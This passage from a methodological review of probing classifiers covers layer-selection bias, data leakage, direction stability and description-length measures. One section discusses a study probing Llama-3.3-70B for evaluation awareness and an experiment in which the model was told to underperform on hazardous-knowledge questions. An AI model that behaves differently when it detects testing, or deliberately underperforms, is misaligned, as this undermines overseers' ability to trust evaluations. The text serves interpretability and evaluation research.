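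|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 |
| 0.9 | 0.813 |
| 0.99 | 0.804 |

The bias also grows with the number of layers. With independent errors of 0.02, the best layer's score is on average 0.033 too high in a 12-layer model and 0.049 too high in an 80-layer model. Comparing the two models by their best layers therefore favours the deeper one by about 0.016, even if all their layers are equally good.

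The location of the best layer is also uncertain. In the 32-layer example, each layer is equally likely to score highest, so the top layers in two studies with separate test sets would be about 11 layers apart on average. If the errors are equally correlated between all layers, the top layer's lead shrinks, but each layer is still equally likely to score highest. A layer that is truly better can also score lower by chance. If two layers have true AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.800 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the worse layer will score higher about 29% of the time.

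Wang and colleagues, studying grammaticality, chose the layer on validation data and scored it on test data. This removes the selection bias from the score, but the chosen layer may still have scored highest on the validation data by chance. A researcher can check this by resampling the validation items and counting how often each layer scores highest. If the top layer varies between 12 and 20 across resamples, the data do not support a claim about layer 16 in particular.

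### 480 probes for evaluation awareness

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for directions in Llama-3.3-70B that separate test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. They computed a difference-in-means probe for each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 in total. For each dataset, they kept the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC on one benchmark, the "stages_oversight" part of the Situational Awareness Dataset. The six selected probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829 on that benchmark.

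Each of these figures comes from the best of 80 layers, so it is probably somewhat too high. This bias is unlikely to explain the main result. The probe that Nguyen and colleagues used in later experiments had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.517 for random directions at the same layer. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.02, choosing among 80 layers would add at most about 0.05. A stricter control would also have chosen the best of 80 layers for the random directions.

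The four best probes came from layers 23 and 24, and Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier layers encode evaluation awareness more distinctly. But all the probes were tested on the same prompts and shared some of the same chance errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the six selected probes on other datasets, with benchmark questions as test prompts and real user requests as ordinary ones. They did not use these datasets to choose the layers, so layer selection cannot have inflated the accuracies on them. The extra test does not correct the original AUROCs, though. It also cannot show that layer 23 is better than its neighbours, because it included only the selected layers.

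Testing on these datasets also introduced another selection step, because Nguyen and colleagues chose their final probe partly because it did best on them. Its accuracy there is therefore the best of six. New data of this kind also can't rule out a confound shared with the old data. Benchmark questions often have a more rigid format than user requests, and Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured.

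### Near-duplicates on both sides of a split

Leakage occurs when information about the test examples gets into the training set. In probing, it often comes from randomly splitting a dataset that contains near-duplicates, such as paraphrases of the same question or photographs of the same animal. The probe can then classify a test example by matching it to a near-duplicate in the training set.

Suppose every example has one near-duplicate, and a probe has learned only to repeat the near-duplicate's label if the near-duplicate was in the training set and to guess otherwise. If the researcher randomly assigns 80% of the examples to the training set, about 80% of the test examples will have their near-duplicate there.

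| Labels of the two near-duplicates | Accuracy with a random split | Accuracy if near-duplicates stay together |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 90% | 50% |
| Opposite | 10% | 50% |

Leakage can lower a probe's score as well as raise it. In datasets of contrast pairs, the two versions in a pair commonly have opposite labels. In one pair from the evaluation-awareness study, the question is whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the versions differ only in whether the answer is A or B. A probe that memorised the question would tend to give both versions the same label and get one wrong.

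Leakage can also change a ranking, because it has a larger effect where individual examples are easy to recognise. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe memorised random word labels better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. If near-duplicates with the same label appear in both the training and validation sets, the hyperparameter search tends to favour weak penalties and flexible probes, since memorising improves the validation score.

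Keeping each group of related examples in the same split prevents this. Nolting and colleagues held out all examples from certain gorillas, and Johny and Sankoorikal did the same with patients. These groups are easy to overlook when a researcher generates new examples from old ones. In the Gemini study, no prompt appeared in more than one split, and the researchers made their jailbreak test prompts (disguised harmful requests) from requests already in the evaluation set.

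### Similar scores and different directions

Two probes with similar scores can point in different directions. Agreement between directions is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If two entries of a representation carry identical signals, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second have the same score but a cosine similarity of 0. Either probe works as a detector, but adding their directions to the activations would change different entries, and only one of those changes might affect later layers.

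A low cosine similarity does not always mean that two probes detect different things. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a version that takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so the weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the activations have two entries, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.32, but their scores have a correlation above 0.999. In the study's experiments on truthfulness, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes worked on a different domain, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

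The weighted measure can be misleading for steering. Adding the direction (1, 3) to an activation moves the second entry by 300 standard deviations, which could strongly affect the model, while adding (1, 0) does not move that entry.

Researchers often test whether a probe's direction depends on the particular training sample by resampling the training examples with replacement and refitting the probe. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) does this 200 times with 32 training pairs, and counts a direction as stable if the refitted directions' average cosine similarity with the original exceeds 0.8.

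That threshold is weaker than it looks, because the resampled and original directions share training examples. Take a difference-in-means probe in a space with many dimensions, and let $s$ be the squared length of the sampling error divided by that of the true direction. The expected cosine similarities are roughly

$$\text{resampled and original: } \sqrt{\frac{1+s}{1+2s}} \qquad\qquad \text{two separate samples: } \frac{1}{1+s}$$

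Comparing a probe's original direction with one trained on resampled data can overstate how stable the direction is, because the two training sets share examples. Even if the direction is pure noise, the cosine similarity is about 0.71, and a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to only 0.44 between probes trained on separate samples. For a maximum-margin probe, pure noise gives about 0.80, because a repeated example has no more influence than a single one. Training probes on separate halves of the data avoids this problem, although each probe then has fewer examples.

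A cosine similarity near 1 between probe directions from different runs suggests that the direction depends little on the seed or data sample. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which probes a model of chemical structures, found a median cosine similarity close to 1 under resampling for nearly all properties. In *MIRAGE*, the logistic regression directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 across three seeds.

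A stable probe direction can still lead to an unstable conclusion. TCAV, a method for explaining image classifiers, trains a linear probe to separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. The TCAV score is the fraction of images of a class, such as zebras, for which a small move along the probe's direction would raise the classifier's score for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the direction falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. The TCAV score may still vary, because it depends only on the sign of each effect, and a tiny change in direction can flip the sign of an effect close to zero. Their result also treats the concept images as fixed, so a new set of striped images could give a different direction however large $N$ is.

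A direction that detects a property well may change it poorly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests a family of directions and finds that the best one for steering lies closer to the difference in means than the best one for probing. In a comparison across layers for truthfulness and sentiment, this held for 59 of 60 combinations.

Nguyen and colleagues had little success steering Llama with their probe directions. When they told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They scaled the normalised directions by at most 1, so the added vectors may have been too short to have much effect.

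### Directions that follow the background

A probe's direction can also be stable but represent the wrong thing. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied this in *Probing the Probes*, using 148 kinds of objects and the image classifier ResNet50. For each kind, they trained an unregularized logistic regression probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not.

They then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without the object. The second probe for horses, for example, never saw a horse in training. The second probes distinguished images with the real objects from images without them with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes. The average cosine similarity between the directions of an object's original and second probes was 0.62, compared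 with 0.44 between the directions for sink and toilet, two objects found in similar scenes.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the original probes' accuracy comes from features that accompany the object, such as grass around a horse. But their procedure creates some of the overlap between the original probe and the second one. The images that the first probe mistakes for horses all lie on the positive side of its boundary, so a second probe trained to detect those images will tend to point in a similar direction and recognise some real horses.

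Their alignment measures give more direct evidence. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy after they replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. For augmentation robustness, they altered the images, for instance by flipping them or removing the colour, and measured how much of the resulting change in activations lay along the probe's direction. A random direction in so many dimensions would score above 0.99, so a high value means little by itself.

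| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference in means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Trained to match object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression, same weights at every image position | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Trained to match outlines, same weights at every position | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

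Logistic regression does little better than chance on images with new backgrounds. The pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may harm any probe, but the probes trained on outlines lose much less accuracy. Logistic regression beats those probes by a wide margin on ordinary accuracy but loses to them on hard accuracy.

Over five repetitions, the standard deviation for logistic regression was 0.006 for ordinary accuracy and 0.004 for hard accuracy. The probes therefore relied on the background about equally every time, so repeating the experiment could not have exposed this reliance.

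## Measures designed to depend less on probe settings

Accuracy describes one trained probe, so any setting that changes the probe can change the result. Several research groups have proposed measures that also reflect how hard it was to reach a given accuracy, such as how many labels the probe needed or how complex it had to be. The best known is description length, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

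### Sending labels with a probe

Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of a dataset, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, she can send that label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The total over all labels is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits, summed over the dataset.

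Bob does not have the trained probe at the start, so the description length must also include the bits needed to get it to him. Voita and Titov use two codes that do this differently.

With the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice never sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training recipe and a random seed. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it for the second block, then train a new probe on both blocks, and so on. The total is

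$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on those labels. For 1,000 binary labels, the calculation might look like this:

| Labels in the block | Labels used to train the probe | Bits per label | Cost in bits |
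|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.3 | 180 |
| 1,000 | | | 460 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits, so the compression is 1000/460, or 2.17. A representation that the probe learns from quickly has a shorter code, because fewer labels are encoded at the high number of bits per label needed early on.

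Suppose a probe trained on all 1,000 labels needs 0.25 bits per label. If Bob had this probe from the start, he would need only 250 bits to recover the labels. Voita and Titov interpret the other 210 bits as the description length of the probe itself. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a similar estimate, the area between the learning curve and the loss at which it levels off. This interpretation was informal until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the extra bits are an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. That description length is relative to the weights the training algorithm tends to produce, so it still depends on the algorithm.

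The variational code includes the cost of the probe explicitly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the probe's weights. Alice then fits a second distribution, $\beta$, to make the total as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[B(\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the number of bits that the weights take, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\beta$ is from the prior. The second is the number of bits that the labels take, averaged over $\beta$, where $B(\theta)$ is the number for a probe with weights $\theta$. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of 0.5 takes 2.8 bits if Alice specifies it with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.1 bits with a standard deviation of 0.01. Weights that can be imprecise without hurting the predictions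 therefore take fewer bits.

### Ten probes on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which every word has a fixed random tag. They trained probes on about 950,000 words, using representations from ELMo's three layers. Their default probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then for the random tags.

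| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, it kept 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random tags.

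Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe settings. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the settings, but both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten. They conclude that using description length does not require a search for probe settings.

The accuracy result is partly right. At layer 0, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so a probe can look up its random tag but can't always predict its real one, which may depend on the context. The random tags are therefore more predictable once the probe has memorised them, but description length also counts the bits needed to memorise them. If the trained probe's loss is also lower on the random tags, each further label takes fewer bits to encode for the random task. With enough text, the random task's code would then become shorter than the real task's, as long as the text contained few new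 words.

The ten settings differed only in the number of hidden layers (one or two) and their width (50 to 1,000 units). Voita and Titov trained every probe with Adam at an initial learning rate of 0.001. Their results therefore do not show that description length is stable when the optimiser, learning rate, feature scale or penalty changes.

Description length may be more sensitive than accuracy to some of these settings, because it depends on how confident the probe is. A binary probe with 90% accuracy encodes each label in 0.47 bits on average if it always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. With the same 90% accuracy but a probability of 0.999, each mistake takes about 10 bits and the average rises to 1.00, the same as guessing. An unpenalised probe on separable training data becomes more confident as training continues, and the early blocks of the online code are often small enough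 to be separable. The penalty and the stopping point could therefore affect the code length a great deal.

The code lengths still varied across the ten settings. At layer 0, the online code ranged from 163 to 173 kilobits for the real tags and from 275 to 438 for the random ones, with longer codes for narrower probes. A researcher can rely on which task has the shorter code across these settings, but the size of the difference depends on the probe's width.

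On the real tags, layer 1 ranked above layer 2 in all ten settings, both by accuracy and by each of the two codes. But changing the random seed could reverse the order by accuracy. With one seed, the default probe scored 97.48 on layer 1 and 97.31 on layer 2, and with another it scored 97.38 and 97.48. The layers' code lengths stayed well apart over five seeds. This stability may come partly from adding up the loss on hundreds of thousands of labels, which averages out much of the noise in individual probes.

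### Where the two codes disagree

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version in which all weights above the embedding layer were random. They tested two layers on each of seven tasks, including named entity labelling and coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing). The trained network had higher accuracy and a shorter online code in all 14 comparisons.

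The variational code was shorter for the trained network in 13 comparisons. The exception was coreference at layer 2, where the variational code took 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one. The online code took 55 kilobits for the trained network and 65 for the random one in the same comparison.

The codes also rank layers differently on some tasks. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 for every task, which is true of the variational code. But the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 for named entities (26 kilobits against 27) and for relations between nouns (8.6 against 8.8), and accuracy is also higher at layer 2 on both tasks. These differences are small and may be noise, but a researcher looking for the best layer could still reach a different answer with each code.

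### Priors, orders and blocks

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that the variational code depends on the prior, so a researcher can always choose a prior that makes a particular kind of probe look simple. In the example above, the weight of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 2.8 bits. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, the same weight takes 5.9 bits. For a probe with 10,000 such weights, the wider prior adds 31 kilobits without changing the probe's predictions.

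The online code has no explicit prior, but its length depends on how the labels are divided into blocks. If Alice sends the 1,000 labels from the earlier example in blocks of 200 and 800, the first block takes 200 bits and the second takes 400, because she encodes all 800 labels with the probe trained on the first 200. The total rises from 460 to 600 bits and the compression falls to 1.67, even though the representation and the learning curve are the same. Compression values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same block schedule. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, roughly doubling the endpoint each time.

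The order of the examples also affects the code length. If all the grammatical sentences come before the ungrammatical ones, the first probes learn to predict "grammatical" with great confidence, and the first ungrammatical sentences then take many bits to send. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that random shuffling turns this effect into variance between runs. They recommend using the same order for everything being compared, or averaging over several orders. Their definition of the online code also specifies the training algorithm, including the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule.

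Voita and Titov's standard training procedure uses the loss on a development set of about 40,000 labelled words to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop. If the online code is trained the same way, Bob also needs the development labels, which the code length does not include. These labels far outnumber those in the first block, which contains only about 950 words.

Some recent studies update a single probe instead of training a new one for each block, which takes much less computation. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a model for forecasting time series, tests its probe on each new batch, then updates it on that batch and some older examples. The probe may therefore be far from its best fit when the next batch arrives, and a learning rate that is too low for one representation would lengthen that representation's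 code throughout. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which evaluates explanations that mark important parts of a model's input, also uses description-length probes.

### A ranking that changes with the dataset

Both codes also depend on the total number of labels. With the representation in the earlier example, which we can call A, each label after the first 1,000 might take 0.25 bits. With a second representation, B, the four blocks might take 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4 bits per label, but later labels only 0.1 bits each.

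| Labels sent | Code length with A | Code length with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 460 | 600 |
| 1,500 | 585 | 650 |
| 10,000 | 2,710 | 1,500 |

A has the shorter code up to about 1,930 labels, and B does after that. With 1,500 labels, A still ranks better by description length, although a probe trained on all of them has a much lower loss on B. When learning curves cross, the ranking by description length changes later than the ranking by loss, because the code length still includes the losses from before the crossing.

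*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, by Whitney and colleagues, responds to this problem. Its loss-data framework plots a probe's expected loss on new data, $L(n)$, against the number of training examples, $n$, and treats each measure as a property of this curve. Test loss is the height of the curve at one value of $n$. Mutual information corresponds to the height with unlimited data, if the probe is flexible enough. Description length is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset.

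Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task and to measure how much it takes to get there:

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(n)-\varepsilon\big) \qquad\qquad \varepsilon\text{SC} = \min\{\,n : L(n)\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$-sample complexity ($\varepsilon$SC) is the number of examples at which the curve reaches that line. If the loss never rises as examples are added, further examples change neither value after the curve reaches the line. If the dataset is too small for the probe to reach $\varepsilon$, the researcher can report only a lower bound.

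They tested the measures on three representations of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset: the last hidden layer of a network trained to classify photographs, the raw pixels, and eight numbers from an autoencoder trained on the digits. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| | Photograph network | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length with 60 examples | 123 | 147 | 94 |
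| Loss with 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length with 31,936 examples | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | more than 1,705 |
| Sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | more than 31,936 |

The autoencoder ranks first by both loss and description length with 60 examples, and the photograph network ranks first by both with 31,936. The pixels and the autoencoder show the same delay as in the worked example. With 31,936 examples, the pixels have the lower loss, but the autoencoder still has the shorter description length.

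In this experiment, Whitney and colleagues avoided two problems from earlier sections. They standardised every representation, and they gave the probes the same number of updates at every dataset size, so larger datasets did not also mean longer training. They averaged the results over eight random seeds.

Among ELMo's layers, layer 0 had the shortest description length with 461 examples, but layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838. Layer 1 had the lowest loss both times, although with 461 examples its loss was only slightly lower than layer 0's (0.74 against 0.75). With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sample complexity was 237,967 for layer 1 and 474,838 for layer 2, while probes on layer 0 never reached the target.

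(The published surplus description lengths for ELMo do not quite fit the definition. They should be at least the description length minus $\varepsilon n$, which is about 5,200 for layer 1 and 18,000 for layer 2, but the paper gives 2,765 and 7,070. Perhaps the two measures came from different points on the curve. The order of the layers is the same either way.)

### Choosing the target loss

The new measures require choosing a loss threshold $\varepsilon$ instead of a dataset size, and this choice can also reverse a ranking. With 60 training digits, only the autoencoder has a loss below 0.8, so it has the lowest sample complexity of the three representations at $\varepsilon = 0.8$, but it has the highest at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

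This choice is at least easier to justify than an arbitrary dataset size. Someone building a detector may know how accurate it has to be, and can then use the sample complexity to estimate how many labels to collect. (The definition also works with accuracy in place of loss.) For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as $\varepsilon$. This guarantees that $\varepsilon$ is no lower than the best possible loss given the raw data, but $\varepsilon$ then depends on how well the large model was trained. If $\varepsilon$ is lower than any probe can reach, both measures are infinite.

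Both are also hard to estimate precisely. The MNIST experiment used 20 dataset sizes, each about 1.6 times the one before. A sample complexity of 31,936 therefore means that the loss fell below 0.1 somewhere between about 20,400 and 31,936 examples. For surplus description length, Whitney and colleagues prove an error bound for losses between 0 and 1:

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2K}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of independent datasets, each with $M$ training examples and one test example, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, keeping the error below 50 would take about 2,100 datasets, or 2.1 million examples. The experiments instead used repeated samples from a single dataset, which the theorem does not cover.

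Donoway and colleagues avoid choosing $\varepsilon$ by using the test loss that the final model actually reached. Their excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{online}} - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

In the first example, a final test loss of 0.25 bits gives an excess of 460 − 250 = 210 bits. This measure was developed for fine-tuning, to estimate how much a model learned from its training data. Using it to rank representations would be risky, because poor training can make it smaller. If the final probe had a test loss of 0.4 bits, the excess would be only 60 bits, which would normally suggest that there was little to learn. The excess can even be negative if training makes predictions on new data worse, for instance because the learning rate is too high.

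Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures still depend on the training algorithm, including the probe's architecture, and suggest combining several algorithms in future work.

### Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, let each representation have the probe that suits it best. They score a probe by its evidence, which is the probability of all the labels, averaged over the probe's possible weights:

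$$p(y\mid h,P) = \int p(y\mid h,\theta)\;p(\theta\mid P)\,d\theta$$

$P$ stands for the type of probe and the strength of its weight decay, which determines how widely the prior $p(\theta\mid P)$ spreads the weights. A probe that is too simple gives the labels a low probability with any weights. A very flexible probe can fit the labels, but only with a tiny share of its possible weights, so the average probability over all its weights under the prior is also low. A representation's score is the highest evidence that any $P$ in the chosen family achieves.

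The negative logarithm of the evidence is also a description length. It equals the cost of an online code that sends one label at a time and predicts each label by averaging over all weights, in proportion to how well they fit the labels so far. This version of the code does not depend on the order of the labels. For example, if we know nothing about a coin and give every bias equal prior probability, the sequence of three heads and a tail has a probability of

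$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac15 = \tfrac1{20}$$

If the tail comes first, the factors are 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and their product is again 1/20. There are also no blocks, but the total still depends on the number of labels.

For real probes the integral is too hard to compute, so Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation:

$$\log p(y\mid h,P) \approx \log p(y\mid h,\theta^*) + \log p(\theta^*\mid P) + \tfrac{m}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12\log|H|$$

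Here $\theta^*$ contains the $m$ trained weights, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the penalised loss curves around them. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is quadratic around it, so the optimiser still matters. Immer and colleagues trained all their probes with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1 for 500 epochs.

Their family of probes contained linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. Each group of weights had its own weight decay, which could take any strength. They applied the method to 28 tasks, including parts of speech, tense, number and case in six languages, and four sentence-level tasks in English.

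Some of the results go against common assumptions about probes. On the word-level tasks, the best probe for a pretrained representation usually had at least one hidden layer, so a study restricted to linear probes would have used an unsuitable probe for most representations. Linear probes could also be too flexible. On German parts of speech, a linear probe on BERT with weak weight decay had a much lower loss on the training data than on the test data, and its evidence was lower than with stronger weight decay. The evidence can therefore guide the choice of weight decay without a validation set.

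The evidence also favoured fastText over BERT on tense, although fastText gives each word the same vector in every context. In Turkish, fastText came first on all the word-level tasks. Immer and colleagues suggest this is because fastText builds its vectors from parts of words, which suits a language that forms words by adding many endings. BERT was better for case in the other languages and for dependency labels in all of them.

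In Immer and colleagues' study, model evidence never ranked random representations above trained ones, whereas accuracy has sometimes ranked the two level. This is weaker support for the method than it seems, because the random representation was a new random vector for every example. It contained no information, so a well-regularised probe could only predict the most common label. The random networks and random word vectors in earlier studies did at least identify the words. Immer and colleagues also included a baseline of that kind, with one random vector per word, and it scored better than pure noise, as it should.

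### Many probes, or none

In Pareto probing, from the earlier paper by Pimentel and colleagues, researchers measure both the accuracy and the complexity of probes. They train many probes and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it (the hypervolume) is the representation's score.

Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity either by the size of a linear probe's weight matrix or by how well an MLP could memorise shuffled labels. When they used the weight matrix, fastText and even a representation of only the word's identity beat BERT at every level of complexity on part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. They took this as a sign that the task was too easy, since looking up each word's usual tag gave an accuracy of 72% to 87%. On full dependency parsing, which requires the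 grammatical structure of the whole sentence, BERT had a hypervolume of 0.57 in English, compared with 0.40 for fastText. In Marathi, fastText was slightly ahead, by 0.27 to 0.25.

They acknowledge that the findings depend on the measure of complexity. The researcher must also set a maximum complexity, because the area would otherwise have no limit.

*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) does not train a probe. The motivation was that repeated runs of the same classifier on one task, predicting the meanings of prepositions, differed in accuracy by up to about 8 points. The method starts with each training example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters with the same label, skipping any merge that would make the new cluster's region overlap a cluster with a different label. If it ends with as many clusters as labels, a linear boundary can separate every pair of labels.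 The distances between clusters show how much room there is for such boundaries.

For 17 parts of speech, four of the five representations had 17 clusters, and the fifth, RoBERTa-large, had 1,487. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the training examples with RoBERTa-large, so a few hard-to-fit examples may be enough to change the number of clusters greatly. Cover's count implies that the number of clusters is not very informative when there are no more examples than dimensions.

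The distances have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the scale of the activations. Making all activations ten times as large makes the distances ten times as large, without changing which examples belong together. When Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT to recognise relations between nouns, the smallest distance between clusters grew from 0.42 to 4.73, while the best classifier's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.0%. Some of the increase in distance could reflect larger activations.

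The table lists the choices that each measure makes less important and those that a researcher still has to make and report.

| Measure | What it removes or reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Online description length | Dependence on a single training set size; effect of probe width on the order of tasks (in the ELMo experiment) | Example order, blocks, dataset size, optimiser, penalty |
| Variational description length | Choice of probe width, since training removes unneeded units | Prior, dataset size, optimiser |
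| Surplus description length | Dataset size, once the loss reaches $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$, type of probe, optimiser, penalty |
| $\varepsilon$-sample complexity | Dataset size, once the loss reaches $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$, the sizes tried, type of probe, optimiser, penalty |
| Bayesian evidence | Choice of probe type and weight decay within a family; example order | The family and its priors, the approximation, optimiser, dataset size |
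| Pareto hypervolume | Choice of a single level of complexity | Measure of complexity and its maximum, optimiser, dataset size |
| DirectProbe | Type of probe, optimiser, initial weights | Feature scale, number of examples, clustering rule |

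## What papers report about probe training and what they leave out

Every measure in the table above requires the researcher to choose some settings. A paper can report a setting so that other people can repeat the experiment, and it can also test the setting by changing it and checking whether the conclusion holds. Some studies report nearly every setting but test few of them. The three papers below handle their settings very differently, but three examples are too few to show how common each practice is.

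### Three papers

Bajwa and Poesio's study of safety-relevant behaviours lists the training settings for every probe in a table. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on Llama-2-13B to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that the source text in the prompt does not support. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained probes to identify the words in simple sentences and the tokens in short sequences.

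| | Bajwa and Poesio | CH-Wang and colleagues | Zhang and McCoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | L-BFGS; AdamW for the attention probe | Adam | Not named in the appendix sections on probes |
| Learning rate | 0.005 (attention probe) | Between 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Batch size | Whole training set | Between 20 and 100 | 256 |
| Penalty | λ = 10; weight decay 0.001 for the attention probe | None | None mentioned in those sections |
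| Stopping | At most 1,000 iterations; 200 epochs for the attention probe | After 10 epochs without improvement | After 5, 20 or 50 epochs |
| Origin of the settings | Logistic regression settings copied from an earlier study | Small grid search for each task | No automated search for the sentence probes |

CH-Wang and colleagues chose a learning rate and batch size for each of three tasks but reported them as ranges, so readers can't tell which values each task used. These choices could matter because the probes had no regularization penalty. For one task, continuing a conversation, they trained on about 650 model responses, 70% of the 924 they had labelled. Llama-2-13B's vectors have 5,120 entries, so the training responses are almost certainly separable, and the learning rate and stopping point help determine which separating probe training produces. The stopping point depended on a validation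 set of only about 90 responses.

CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that probes reach 95% of their peak performance as early as layer 4. Their search chose settings for each task rather than each layer, so early and late layers apparently shared a learning rate. If early activations are smaller, as is common in language models, a shared rate would tend to lower the performance of probes on early layers. Tuning each layer separately might strengthen the claim about layer 4 but flatten the gradual rise they found up to layers 10 to 20.

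Zhang and McCoy tested a formula for how models combine concepts in their activations. They used it to construct linear probes and compared these with probes trained in the usual way. For the trained sentence probes, they checked the logs to confirm that the validation loss had levelled off, but ran no automated search because they considered the task too simple to need one. For the constructed probes, they searched for a regularisation strength between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{12}$. This difference could make the constructed probes look closer to the trained ones than they would if both were tuned equally.

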